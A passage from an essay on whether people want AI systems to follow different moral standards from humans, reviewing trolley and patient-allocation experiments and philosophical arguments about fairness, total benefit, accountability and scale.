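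Chen and Xie cite this work as evidence that people expect more utilitarian choices from AI, but it doesn't show that. In Experiment 1, participants thought worse of the AI whichever option it took. For a fork, they would have to favour one option more strongly for the AI than for the human. On the morality scale, the AI's average was 52.5 for switching the trolley and 53.7 for doing nothing, while the worker's was 60.9 for switching and 62.5 for doing nothing. The difference between the two preferences is

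$$(52.5 - 53.7) - (60.9 - 62.5) = 0.4$$

points out of 100, or practically nothing. The students disliked having an AI in the story, and had no different view of what it should have done.

The footbridge results are even less help in answering this question, because the two experiments found opposite patterns and neither found a statistically significant interaction between the agent and the act. In Experiment 2, with 194 students, pushing the victim scored 33 points lower on permissibility than doing nothing when the agent was an AI, and 18 points lower when it was a human. On its own, that would suggest that people want AI to follow rules more strictly than humans. In the footbridge case of Experiment 3, the gap was smaller for the AI, at 12 points, than for the human, at 22 points. Chance is the most likely explanation for both patterns.

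Another problem with trolley cases is that the option that saves the most people nearly always requires the agent to act. Zhang and colleagues note a criticism by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and others that traditional dilemmas cannot separate a concern for consequences or rules from a general preference for action or inaction. Someone who thinks machines should never intervene without an order would give the same answer as someone who believes in strict rules against killing. Allocation dilemmas are better in this respect because the hospital acts whether it treats B or tosses a coin.

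### When the engineers come into view

Chen and Xie's experiment reuses Malle's mine train scenario and adds the engineers who program the robot. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 American adults, using quotas to approximate the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant read one of four versions. In one, a repairman stood at the switch. In another, it was an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". The other two versions added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Participants judged the robot in one of these and, in the other, judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train. Everyone said whether diverting the train was permissible. They also said whether the repairman or robot should divert it or, if they were judging the engineers, whether the engineers should program the robot to do so.

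| Agent that participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Agent should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programming mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People's answers about whether the agent should divert the train did not differ significantly between the repairman and the robot (p = 0.143), and Chen and Xie conclude that people judge the two in much the same way. But with about 250 people in each group, the data are consistent with support for diverting the train being anywhere from about 2 percentage points higher for the repairman to about 13 points higher for the robot. This rules out a large difference in which people want robots to follow rules more than humans do. It leaves room for a moderate difference in which they want robots to favour total benefit more, like the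 one Malle's group first reported.

Mentioning engineers made a clearer difference, at least compared with the plain robot. Support for diverting the train was 10.4 points lower when participants judged a robot they knew engineers had programmed (p = 0.008), and 13.4 points lower when they judged the engineers (p = 0.001). Chen and Xie call this a programmer visibility effect. But compared with the repairman, support was only 4.8 points lower for the programmed robot (p = 0.233) and 7.8 points lower for the engineers (p = 0.058), and neither difference was statistically significant. Part of the apparent drop comes from the unusually high support for the plain robot.

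The results for permissibility are slightly different. The share of people who thought the switch permissible was 9.3 points lower for the programmed robot than for the repairman (p = 0.027), and the share who thought it permissible for the engineers to program the robot that way was 8.2 points lower than for the repairman (p = 0.050). People are probably stricter about a machine when they think about who made it. It is less certain whether they are stricter about a machine than about a human at the switch, which is the comparison a value fork depends on.

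Some individuals also distinguished between what the agent should do and what was permissible. Of the 333 people who said that diverting the train was impermissible, 89 said that the agent should do it anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic case the duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. A designer who banned every action that people judged impermissible would therefore build a system that about a quarter of those people did not want.

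Kneer and Viehoff have an explanation for the similar results for the repairman and the robot. As cited by Chen and Xie, they observe that differences between human and AI agents are unlikely to appear in standard sacrificial dilemmas because most people already favour the utilitarian option. Part of the reason could be arithmetic. Suppose that using an AI instead of a human doubles the odds that someone rejects the option with the greatest total benefit. If 50% of people reject it for a human, 67% would reject it for an AI. If only 5% reject it for a human, the share would rise to just under 10%, a change that a survey could easily miss.

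Opinion about the mine train wasn't that lopsided. About 27% thought the repairman should not divert it. Doubling the odds would have put the figure for the robot at about 42%, but it was 21%. A difference that large, in the direction Kneer and Viehoff found with scarce resources, would have been hard to miss here. So if the difference they found is large, it is probably specific to allocation and does not come from a general wish for machines to give less weight to total benefit.

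### A rule or a machine?

Chen and Xie offer two explanations of the programmer effect. The first is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule. A repairman who diverts a train decides only for that train, while engineers who program a robot to do it also decide for every future train. The second is that people object to giving a machine such a task at all, whatever it then does. Chen and Xie point out that both could be true of the same person, who might dislike delegation because it makes a rule out of a decision that should depend on the circumstances.

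Participants also explained their answers in a sentence or two, and Chen and Xie used a language model to sort these explanations into themes. They treat the results as tentative. Objections to robots making life-or-death decisions appeared in 7.6% of the explanations about the plain robot and 12.4% of those about the programmed robot, which fits the idea that people dislike delegation. But they appeared in only 5.6% of the explanations about the engineers, for whom support was lowest. If delegation were the main worry, participants judging the engineers, who did the delegating, would probably have mentioned it more often.

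The standing-rule explanation fits the engineers better, but participants' own explanations don't directly support it either. None of the eight themes is about turning a single decision into a policy. The objection that diverting the train is killing rather than letting die was more common for the engineers (12.0%) than for either robot (7.2%), and close to the rate for the repairman (14.2%). Some participants may have thought of the engineers as people who were about to kill someone.

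The two explanations would have different consequences in the hospital. If people object to standing rules, they should object at least as strongly as they do to the AI when a human committee writes a rule that doctors must always treat the patient with more years to gain. Under that rule, a patient with a worse prognosis than a rival would always lose. People might accept one doctor's decision to treat B and still reject the rule. Kneer and Viehoff's participants may have seen the AI as a policy and the human as a person making a single choice. In that case, the difference in their judgments would be between policies and single decisions, and they would judge a hospital committee's rule by the same standard as the AI.

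Researchers could test this by adding the committee as a third kind of decision-maker. They could also vary how the robot acquired its behaviour. Chen and Xie's participants read that engineers had programmed the robot, but not whether the engineers had written an explicit instruction or trained it on data. Chen and Xie think people may judge explicit instructions more strictly because they seem more deliberate. This matters for language models because their developers shape most of their behaviour through training rather than by writing a rule for each situation.

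### Not wanting a machine to decide

People may also object to AI making the decision at all, which is easy to confuse with a value fork. Hüholt and Szech review the best-known evidence for this objection, a 2018 paper by Bigman and Gray. Participants disliked machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray attributed this to a belief that machines lack a complete mind, one that can both think and feel. Having a human oversee the machine reduced the aversion somewhat.

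People's aversion to AI making moral decisions does not tell designers which moral standard the AI should follow. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) presented 254 people with a crash in which the driver or the car's AI had to sacrifice pedestrians, and 269 others with one in which the driver's own life was at stake. In both experiments, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver and generally preferred utilitarian decisions. Dong and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who favoured strict moral rules trusted human drivers more than automated vehicles, even when the vehicles followed the same rules.

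In an allocation experiment, though, aversion to machines making moral decisions could look like a preference for AI to follow a different moral standard from humans. Suppose a participant thinks that no machine should choose which patient lives. If asked whether the AI should treat B or toss a coin, with no option to answer "neither", the participant might pick the coin because the machine then doesn't choose between the patients. The same participant might be happy for a doctor to treat B. Researchers would mistake these answers for a preference for fairness from the AI.

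The mine train results give some reason to doubt this explanation. Someone who doesn't want a robot to decide who dies should want it to leave the switch alone, yet support for diverting the train was, if anything, higher for the plain robot than for the repairman. But leaving the switch alone loses three lives on balance, while tossing the coin between A and B loses only one expected life-year. People could dislike machines making such decisions enough to give up a life-year but not three lives.

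Researchers could easily test whether people prefer fairness from an AI because they don't want a machine to choose. They could offer a third answer, that the AI should pass the decision to a human, and check whether the preference for fairness persists among people who don't pick that answer. They could also use a form of fairness that requires the machine to choose somebody, such as giving priority to the worse off when A is much younger than B. If people still want the AI to favour fairness more than a doctor would, a wish to keep the machine from choosing cannot be the reason.

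### When people have to decide for themselves

Aversion to AI also depends on a person's role. Hüholt and Szech made participants the decision-makers, with real money. Participants could give $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net for one child, or $7 to Helen Keller International, enough for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The first donation was the default. Participants could also pass the decision on to an AI or to another participant, depending on their assigned group. The researchers carried out one in ten of the donations.

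In a study of 800 people, mostly students, 17% of those who could pass the decision to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could pass it to a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the corresponding figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people in every group decided for themselves, but handing the decision to an AI was more popular than handing it to a stranger.

The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated humans fairly closely. But participants had no information about how it would decide, so the experiment doesn't show which standard they wanted it to follow. In the student sample, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, while only about 4% of those who delegated to a person gave that reason. People who delegated to a person more often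 said they wanted to hand over responsibility.

Those stated reasons may be self-serving. In the larger study, some participants faced a real donation and others a hypothetical one. Making the donation real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. It also raised participants' ratings of AI's moral abilities from 2.63 to 2.81 on a five-point scale, but only among those who could delegate to an AI. Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves that the machine is competent when they want to avoid the decision. The change in ratings was small, but participants were randomly assigned to their groups, so earlier differences in their opinions of AI are unlikely to explain it.

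Real consequences therefore widened the gap between AI and human delegates from about 5 points in the hypothetical version to about 14. This is a reason to be careful with value forks too, since the trolley and mine-train experiments used imaginary cases, but this result doesn't show whether real stakes would make a fork larger or smaller.

People who depend on the outcome may view AI decisions differently from people who don't. In the American part of *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), participants chose between a public servant and an AI program to process welfare claims. The public servant would take eight weeks. The AI would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. Of the 506 people who answered from their own point of view, the roughly one-fifth who claimed welfare were on average more averse to the AI than the rest.

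This doesn't test whether people want AI to follow a different moral standard from humans, because the human and the machine differed in speed and accuracy. But the choice resembles the conflict between total benefit and fairness, since quicker payments help many people while the extra errors leave some people with valid claims unpaid. The people most likely to suffer from the errors liked this trade-off least. Opinions about self-driving cars show a similar split. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, who found that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and would like others to buy them, but would prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers no matter what. Surveys of bystanders and of patients may therefore give different answers about whether AI should choose differently from a human, and how.

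### How robust is the fork?

The evidence that people want AI to choose differently from a human in allocation dilemmas is promising but limited. Kneer describes his evidence as a suite of experiments, which is better than a single result, and his finding is about what agents should do, which is the question here. Chen and Xie's experiment doesn't replicate the finding because it deals with a different kind of dilemma. The finding could also change with more research. In the mine train dilemma, a striking difference in how people judged humans and robots in 2015 had largely become a difference in blame ten years later, after many more studies.

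A desire for machines to be impartial could explain both sets of results, but the explanation is weak because it could also fit the opposite result in the choice between patients. People may accept that a human hesitates to kill, but see no reason for a machine to hesitate when four lives are at stake. In Chen and Xie's experiment, the objection that diverting the train is active killing was about twice as common for the repairman as for the robot, which fits this idea. People may also let a doctor use discretion in B's favour, but want a machine to give neither patient an advantage. But impartiality could equally mean counting every year of life the same, in which case the machine should treat B.

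The most obvious need is for independent replications that use several different stories and the same wording for the human and the AI. Varying the size of the benefit would also help. Support for the coin when a human decides falls steeply as the benefit grows, so researchers could find how many extra years it takes for half of people to abandon the coin when a doctor decides, and how many when an AI decides. If the answers were two years for the doctor and five for the AI, a designer would know how much more weight people want the AI to give to fairness, which a percentage from a single scenario can't show.

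Another useful experiment would show the same people both cases. Each participant in Chen and Xie's study saw only one agent, so none had to justify judging the AI and the human differently. Someone who says a doctor should treat B might then decide that the same answer must apply to an AI, or might insist that the machine is different and explain why. If people still gave different answers after comparing the cases, the difference would be a considered opinion. Otherwise, the original difference might be just a reaction to the word "robot". However, participants asked both questions may change their answers to appear consistent or to please the researcher.

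Attitudes could also shift as people get used to AI. Chen and Xie found no sign that participants' knowledge, use or training in AI affected their judgments of the mine train or changed the effect of mentioning engineers. This suggests that familiarity alone won't remove such effects, though comparing people in the same month can't show how a whole society will change. Chen and Xie also cite work by César Hidalgo and colleagues in which, when people thought machines were more capable of planning and acting, they judged them more as they judge humans, paying attention to intentions. If so, forks may shrink as AI agents become more capable. These experiments involved a repair robot, a railway program and a driving system, and people may have different views about a language model that can discuss A and B with their doctors.

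Evidence from other countries is patchy. Komatsu and colleagues compared the United States with Japan, and Hüholt and Szech found no significant difference between Americans and Germans in how much more they delegated to AI, but neither comparison concerned fairness against total benefit. Chen and Xie warn that their American results may not hold in more collectivist societies, and the same caution applies to the allocation result. Attitudes to lotteries may also vary between countries, in which case people in different places would understand "fairness" in a survey question differently.

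The lack of real stakes may be the easiest gap to fill, because Hüholt and Szech's donation task needs only a small change. Researchers could tell participants that either a person or an AI will distribute a real donation between two groups of children, one of which would benefit slightly more. Participants would then choose whether the decision-maker must send the money where it does the most good or draw lots. If they chose the lottery more often for the AI than for the person, the evidence that people want AI to choose differently would be much harder to dismiss.

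## Could the right choice differ for an AI?

Better experiments would show more clearly what people want from an AI, but people could still be wrong to want it. Suppose a doctor has to choose between treating A and B, but goes off duty before deciding, and an AI system takes over. A would still gain 10 years from the treatment and B 12, and one of them will still die. If the doctor would have been right to treat B, it is hard to see how the system could be wrong to do the same.

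The main theories about sharing scarce goods support this thought, because hardly any of them refer to who does the sharing. Whether they are based on life-years, claims or complaints, they depend on facts about A and B, which are the same before and after six o'clock. So anyone who thinks the system should toss a coin but the doctor should not has to find something else that changed and explain why it matters.

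Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, discusses a related view she calls Indifference, which holds that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker. The argument for it is that nobody has a reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, and preferring a human to an equally competent machine just for being human looks like speciesism. Semler rejects Indifference. But her question is who should decide, which is separate from what they should decide. Someone could want the doctor to decide while believing that the doctor and the system should both treat B. Several arguments for a separate AI standard are about who should decide.

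The argument that the right choice cannot differ for an AI is not conclusive, though. Suppose the doctor treats B because B is his cousin. A dies, as A would have if the doctor had counted life-years, but A's family now has an extra complaint. People can object to how someone decided about them as well as to what they lost. So A might reasonably demand something from a machine that A could not demand from a doctor, or the other way round.

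### Reasons for an AI to favour total benefit

Most people think morality lets humans favour their own families, friends and projects to some extent. Someone with a single dose of antidote may give it to her brother rather than to a stranger who would live longer. An AI doesn't have this permission because it has no relatives to favour.

This is a reason for an AI to be impartial, but tossing a coin is as impartial as counting life-years. A doctor on duty isn't allowed to favour relatives either, so the argument makes no difference to A and B. It matters more when the helper would have to sacrifice something. A human lifeguard need not swim into a sea that will probably drown her to save two strangers, but a rescue robot should go in if it would risk only its own parts.

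Humans also have limited time to think. Goodin (1995), in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, points out that people who tried to calculate the best outcome in every choice would have no time left to act. He therefore thinks utilitarianism recommends that people run their private lives by rules and character traits chosen for their good effects. A computer calculates much faster, so a utilitarian might want it to calculate in situations where a human should follow a rule. The two would then use different methods to meet the same moral standard. The doctor's choice does not require a computer's speed, however, because a human can easily subtract 10 from 12.

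Better prediction is a more serious reason. So far the hospital has known exactly how long each patient would live, but real prognoses are often wrong. Suppose the doctor can pick out the patient who would live longer 75% of the time. Following the doctor's prognosis then yields

$$0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 10 = 11.5$$

expected life-years, which is half a year more than a coin toss. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, following its prognosis yields 11.9 years. A coin toss therefore costs half a year when the doctor decides and 0.9 years when the system decides. Someone who thinks a fair chance is worth about eight months of life should want the doctor to toss a coin and the system to treat the patient it expects to live longer.

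This means the two should act differently, and it favours total benefit for the AI, but only because the AI's prognosis is more accurate. If the doctor reads that prognosis before deciding, flipping a coin would sacrifice 0.9 years in the doctor's case too. The argument also fails wherever the system is no more accurate than the doctor.

Predictions about people's lives are often poor. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, trained three kinds of model on Swiss records from 2003 to predict which unemployed people would stay out of work for at least a year. Of the people in the data who had received no assistance, 44% stayed out of work that long. Among the quarter whom the models ranked highest, the figure was 63.3%, so more than a third of the help would have gone to people who were out of work for less than a year.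 When the researchers gave half of the places to the people with the highest scores and drew lots for the rest among people near the cut-off, the success rate fell by only 0.8%. They argue that where predictions are this uncertain, a lottery may not sacrifice any benefit, even though it seems to.

### Reasons for an AI to favour a fair chance

If a doctor makes the decision, A's family can ask for reasons, complain to the hospital, or sue. None of this would affect an AI system the way it affects a doctor, and it may be unclear which of the people who built, bought and ran the system should answer for its decision. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. If nobody answers for the decision, A has a reason to want a procedure that leaves the decision-maker very little power, such as a coin toss.

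A published rule that the patient with more years to gain always gets the treatment would also leave the system little power, but only if its estimates were right. With an unweighted coin toss, nobody has to trust the estimates. The coin toss is therefore a sensible safeguard against power that nobody can check, and it would be just as sensible if the decision-maker were a human official in a dictatorship.

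The hospital could instead try to close the gap by making a doctor responsible for approving the system's choices. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, doubts that this would work. She cites Karen Yeung, who warned in a report for the Council of Europe that people in this position may be reluctant to intervene and may be blamed for systems they only partly control.

Machines may also be better than humans at making random choices. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, observe that people find it hard to choose at random without a device such as a coin. Even with a coin, they cannot easily prove to others, or even to themselves, that they didn't bias the result in their own favour. For a decision of public interest, a human would need something like a notary to certify the draw. An autonomous system can draw at random and act on the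 result at once, and anyone with access to its code can check how it made the draw.

This advantage is small in the hospital, because the doctor could use the same software. The hospital could also assign A the odd numbers and B the even ones, announce this, and use the last digit of the next national lottery draw. Anyone could check the result, and nobody could quietly repeat the draw until B won. Access to the software's code proves little unless someone also confirms that the hospital is running that code and did not discard earlier draws.

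The advantage is much larger when there is no time. A human driver whose brakes fail cannot draw lots between two pedestrians in half a second, and nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. A car's software could draw lots, so if fairness requires giving both pedestrians a chance whenever possible, it requires this of the software but not of the driver. The same principle applies to both, and their duties differ only because their abilities do. The argument still needs a separate reason why the pedestrians should have equal chances, because being able to draw lots is not a reason to do it.

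Susienka's own argument starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of "recognition respect", the respect due to people simply as human moral agents. She thinks that when a doctor refuses someone a life-saving treatment, respect requires a person who understands what this means for that particular life and takes responsibility for the decision. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and argues that an AI system cannot do it because it is not self-conscious and shares none of the patient's vulnerability. She therefore thinks something is missing even when the system reaches the same conclusion as human experts.

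She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. This doesn't settle what the system should do if the hospital uses it anyway, but her reasoning might still support tossing the coin. Broome thinks a chance of treatment can partly stand in for the treatment itself, and perhaps it could also make up for some of the missing recognition. If the system cannot understand what A stands to lose, the hospital can at least have it act as though A's claim counted, by giving A a chance.

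But choosing with a random number generator gives A no more attention than ranking does, and a family who had just lost someone to a coin toss might feel even less recognised. Another part of Susienka's argument supports the coin slightly better. She objects to statistical judgments because they treat people as members of a type, and says she deserves a judgment about her own case. This objection applies to a system that treats B because people like B usually live 12 years, but not to one that doesn't rank A and B. Doctors' prognoses also rely on what happened to similar patients, though, so the objection is hardly specific to machines.

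### Ten thousand cases

One doctor may make a choice like this a few times in a career, but a single AI system could make it in every hospital in a country. Suppose it faces 10,000 pairs of patients and can save only one patient in each pair, either a type-A patient who would gain 10 years or a type-B patient who would gain 12. If it always treats the type-B patient, the survivors gain 120,000 life-years. If it tosses a coin for each pair, they can expect to gain 110,000, which is 10,000 fewer, although 10,000 people survive either way.

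The average loss per pair is still one year, so someone who accepts that loss for one pair can't object just because the total sounds large. But the total is far more predictable. A coin toss for one pair loses either nothing or two years, while the loss over 10,000 pairs will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300 years. Designers who choose the coin toss therefore know in advance roughly how many years of life their patients will lose.

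They also know that if they choose the fixed rule, all 10,000 type-A patients will die without having had a chance in any hospital. When one doctor treats B, A can say that another doctor might have decided differently. If 30% of doctors would toss a coin and the rest would treat B, a type-A patient who doesn't know which doctor is on duty has a 15% chance of treatment.

| Who decides in the 10,000 cases | Expected life-years gained | Type-A patients treated |
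|---|---|---|
| A system that always treats type B | 120,000 | 0 |
| Doctors, 30% of whom toss a coin | 117,000 | about 1,500 |
| A system that always tosses a coin | 110,000 | about 5,000 |

Replacing these doctors with the first system gains 3,000 life-years but removes the 15% chance that type-A patients had. Replacing them with the second loses 7,000 life-years but raises that chance to 50%. The doctors' disagreement had produced an unplanned compromise, which a uniform system ends whichever rule it follows. Scale therefore strengthens the arguments for both total benefit and fairness, because a possible loss of a year or two becomes a certain loss of thousands, and one patient's bad luck becomes the exclusion of a whole group.

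Jain and colleagues don't think human disagreement was ever a good substitute for a lottery. They cite research showing that judges often disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own past decisions about similar ones. Nothing guarantees that such variation gives people chances in proportion to their claims, and social biases often concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised groups. If the 30% of doctors who toss coins all work in rich districts, a type-A patient in a poor district has no chance. So the chance that type-A patients lose when the system is introduced was not necessarily a fair one.

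Some people also face the same system repeatedly. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies use one firm's hiring software, so an applicant whom it underrates may be rejected everywhere. In one simulation, with room for a quarter of the applicants, drawing lots among people near the cut-off reduced the expected benefit by about 2%. When there were more than two decision-makers, the share of applicants rejected by all of them fell by over 20%. Drawing lots would have a similar effect for a patient waiting for an organ. A patient who competes against a type-B patient for four organs in a row is certain to lose every time under the fixed rule, but has a 1 in 16 chance of losing every time if a coin toss decides who gets each organ.

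A uniform rule can also compound earlier unfairness. Jain and colleagues note that predictions of life expectancy partly reflect people's past access to treatment and insurance. If type-A patients would gain fewer years because they had worse care before, a rule that always treats type B favors the patients who already had better care. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* adds data sharing as a reason Broome's view suits AI, along with scale and "algorithmic monoculture", the use of the same few systems everywhere.

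A large enough loss of life-years would still outweigh these reasons for a lottery. If type-B patients would gain 40 years and type-A patients 10, flipping a coin for each of 10,000 pairs would lose 150,000 life-years on average compared with always choosing the type-B patient. Jain and colleagues also accept Brad Hooker's objection to Broome that a lottery can itself be very unfair when one claim is far stronger than the other. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and the other has a 1% chance, even a weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to the second patient, and the first could then reasonably complain.

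### A machine or an official?

Human policies can also operate at this scale. A national guideline requiring every doctor to treat the patient with more years to gain would also exclude type-A patients everywhere, and one requiring every doctor to toss a coin would also lose 10,000 life-years. If scale changes what is right, it does so for the health minister who signs the guideline as much as for the engineers. People have also used lotteries to allocate scarce goods without AI. Schools have used them to admit pupils, and health services used them during the pandemic to allocate COVID-19 treatments.

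Putting a human in the machine's position tests the other arguments too. A doctor whose prognosis is as accurate as the machine's has the same reason to favour total benefit. Lack of accountability is as good a reason to toss a coin when an official is deciding as when a machine is. Even Susienka's argument depends partly on roles, since she focuses on doctors and judges, who already have duties to the people they decide about. A remote committee that ranked patients by number would also fail to bear the moral weight of its decisions.

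If an AI should follow the standard for some human role, we still have to decide which role. Goodin's book is about one candidate, the public official. He argues that the special circumstances of public life favour applying utilitarianism directly, even though those of private life do not. His examples include war and famine. He complains that utilitarians have asked whether each of us should send food to the starving, when they should have asked whether we should collectively reform the social structures that leave people hungry.

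In *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (1998), Goodin adds that people in public roles have a duty to act in this way because of those roles, and he extends the duty to citizens and voters. On this view, a woman who would toss a coin if she owned the only dose of a drug should probably still vote for a hospital rule that favours type B.

If Goodin is right, and a hospital's AI system is in effect a public official, it should treat B, and so should a human official. On this view, officials should follow a different standard from private people, one that favours total benefit, whereas Kneer and Viehoff's participants more often wanted fairness from the AI.

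The idea of public office can also support the opposite conclusion. A public hospital has obligations to A that a private owner of the drug does not, because A is a citizen who helped to pay for the hospital. It would be odd for the hospital to tell A that everyone's claim counts and then adopt a rule under which people like A always lose. Goodin could reply that A's interests did count, at 10 years, and B's at 12. But A wanted a chance, and the dispute between total benefit and fairness is about whether that reply is good enough, so calling the AI an official doesn't settle it. Ordinary opinion isn't clearly on Goodin's side either, since about half of the participants in *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* still chose a coin flip for an ambulance dispatcher when the extra benefit was tiny.

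An AI system also resembles a policy, because people decide in advance how it will act. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in a 2016 paper that programming a self-driving car for accidents is quite unlike the trolley problem. In the trolley problem, one person makes a sudden choice, the outcomes are certain, and the story leaves out legal and moral responsibility. With self-driving cars, many people plan ahead, they can only estimate how likely each outcome is, and someone will have to take responsibility for the results. Chen and Xie make a similar point about programmers in general, who have time, resources and foresight that first responders lack.

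These are differences between planning and reacting. A transport ministry that wrote emergency rules for human drivers would also plan ahead, under uncertainty, and be responsible for the results. The differences mostly affect whether a wrong choice can be excused. A driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic has an excuse that an engineer who spent a year on the software lacks. But an excuse makes a wrong choice easier to forgive without making it right, so the same standard could still apply to both.

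Geoff Keeling defended the use of trolley cases in a 2020 paper, *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. A simple case can show which features of a choice matter even though it leaves others out. That seems right for A and B as well. The exact figures of 10 and 12 years are unrealistic, but they let us first ask whether a fair chance is worth a year, and add uncertainty and scale afterward. Copying the answer straight into a system causes problems. Susienka cites Nassim JafariNaimi, who objects that deriving general rules for cars from trolley cases treats the people in them as objects with a weight and a position.

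Planning ahead does affect one argument for total benefit. Harsanyi's chooser, who doesn't know which patient they are, was only a thought experiment for A and B, because both were already ill. But a health service that adopts a rule for the next ten years can ask people who are still healthy whether they accept it, and most of them don't know whether they would be type A or type B. If the two are equally likely, each of them can expect more life-years from a rule that always treats type B than from a coin toss. That gives them a selfish reason to accept the rule, which A never had. People with a chronic illness, however, may already know that they would be type A, and they could reasonably refuse. The argument applies equally to human policy-makers and AI designers.

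The third possible role is that of a delegate, who acts on somebody else's behalf and whose standard comes from the job. If the hospital has decided to toss coins, a clerk who secretly gives the treatment to B oversteps her authority, even if she is right about life-years. An AI system in her job would overstep in the same way. But an AI assistant that works for B may argue for B's claim, just as B's human lawyer may.

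The remaining argument does concern the type of agent. Semler imagines artificial moral agents that reason about morality as well as people do but have no conscious experience. Unlike humans, they would have no interests of their own that others should respect, and at most a functional equivalent of emotions. She argues that this matters in cases that involve relationships and some forms of responsibility, and that it is sometimes wrong to let such agents decide, even though humans are no better at making the decisions. A change of job would not remove this difference. But this too is a reason to keep the decision away from the machine, and it doesn't favour either the coin or B.

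So the arguments for holding AI to a different standard mostly support the view that different situations can call for different choices. Value forks by definition involve otherwise identical situations, and a doctor who decides once is not in the same situation as a system that decides 10,000 times. The right choice may well differ between them, and may differ often in practice, because hospitals will tend to use AI in large, uniform and impersonal roles. But the right choice for a human in the same role would then be the same as for the AI.

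### If people are wrong about machines

Popular opinion could still be evidence of a difference that philosophers have missed, but how strong that evidence is depends on why people hold the opinion. Suppose people want a machine to toss a coin because they think of machines as cold. A coin toss would not make the machine any warmer, so their preference seems to come from a feeling about machines, not from a reason to toss a coin. If people stopped wanting the coin toss as soon as the system expressed sympathy for A, their original preference would be weak evidence about what is right.

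Suspected bias is different, because if the system tends to underestimate how long people like A will live, the true gap may be less than two years, or A may even be the one who would live longer. Tossing a coin then sacrifices less benefit than it seems to, and people are right to want it. The suspicion is well grounded. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk, although its owner disputes much of the criticism. But someone who wants a biased machine to toss a coin should want the same from a biased doctor. If suspected bias is the whole explanation, people apply the same standard to both and disagree with the designers about the facts.

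People may also choose a coin to avoid responsibility, but Bodenschatz and colleagues found some evidence against this. They asked other participants to judge people who had decided whose earnings to cancel, and half of these judges gave the highest moral rating to someone who had let a computer choose at random. That makes the preference for a coin look more like a moral view, but it doesn't show that it should be stronger for machines.

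Even a completely successful explanation of this sort would leave the moral question open. It would show that people would want the AI to toss a coin whether or not it should, so their preference would no longer be evidence for a separate standard. The answer would then depend on the arguments about prediction, accountability, recognition and scale.

Suppose those arguments fail and treating B is right whoever decides, but the public still wants machines to toss coins. Kneer notes that such a mismatch can create moral problems of its own, and mentions John Danaher's work on the "retribution gap" as an example. Danaher argued in 2016 that when a robot kills someone, people will want somebody to punish. The robot is not a suitable target, and its makers may not have done anything bad enough to deserve punishment. But the desire to punish will remain, and Danaher worried that people would find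 scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

A hospital whose system always treated type B could face something similar. Suppose the treatment is a donor organ, and some donors withdraw because they dislike the system's rule. Without withdrawals, the rule yields 120,000 life-years from 10,000 organs, and flipping coins yields 110,000. If the rule drives away more than about 8% of donors, it yields fewer life-years than flipping coins. Even a smaller loss of donors would mean more deaths. A utilitarian who was sure that the public was wrong to dislike the rule could then still have a reason to make the system flip coins.

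This kind of reason is easy to abuse. If donors withdrew because the system treated immigrants, hardly anyone would think the hospital should stop treating immigrants. It also matters whom the concession harms. Punishing a scapegoat harms someone who did nothing to deserve it. Flipping coins gives half of the organs to type-A patients, who need them just as urgently, instead of to type-B patients who would have lived a little longer. Giving in is therefore easier to defend here than in Danaher's case, but the hospital should first try explaining its rule.

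Most people could also be wrong in the opposite way, by seeing no moral difference between an AI and a human doctor when there is one. Perhaps a system that decides 10,000 cases should give type-A patients a chance, even though a single doctor is morally permitted to treat B. A survey that describes one doctor, one machine and one pair of patients would be unlikely to reveal this mistake, because respondents don't have to think about what happens to all the other patients like A.

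## Whose standard should an AI follow?

The surveys and moral arguments don't settle what the hospital's system should do, but its designers still have to build it. Chen and Xie describe three standards the designers could aim for. The human-actor standard (T1 in their paper) covers how a human should act in the situation. The AI-actor standard (T2) covers how an AI should act in the same situation, and the designer standard (T3) covers how people should program an AI to act in it. The hospital could also use the system only for advice and leave the decision to a doctor.

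If the survey tendencies hold for A and B, most people want a doctor to treat B but want an AI to toss a coin. If designers follow public opinion, a system built to the human-actor standard will treat B, and one built to the AI-actor standard will toss a coin. A doctor would probably treat B. The designer standard's implications are harder to predict because Chen and Xie tested it only on a case involving a runaway mine train. These predictions concern what people would accept, which may not be what is right.

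### The standard for doctors

The human-actor standard is familiar. Doctors have guidelines, professional codes and a long record of complaints and court cases, and a designer can ask experienced doctors whether a given choice was right. Under this standard, A's chances also don't depend on whether a doctor or a machine is on duty.

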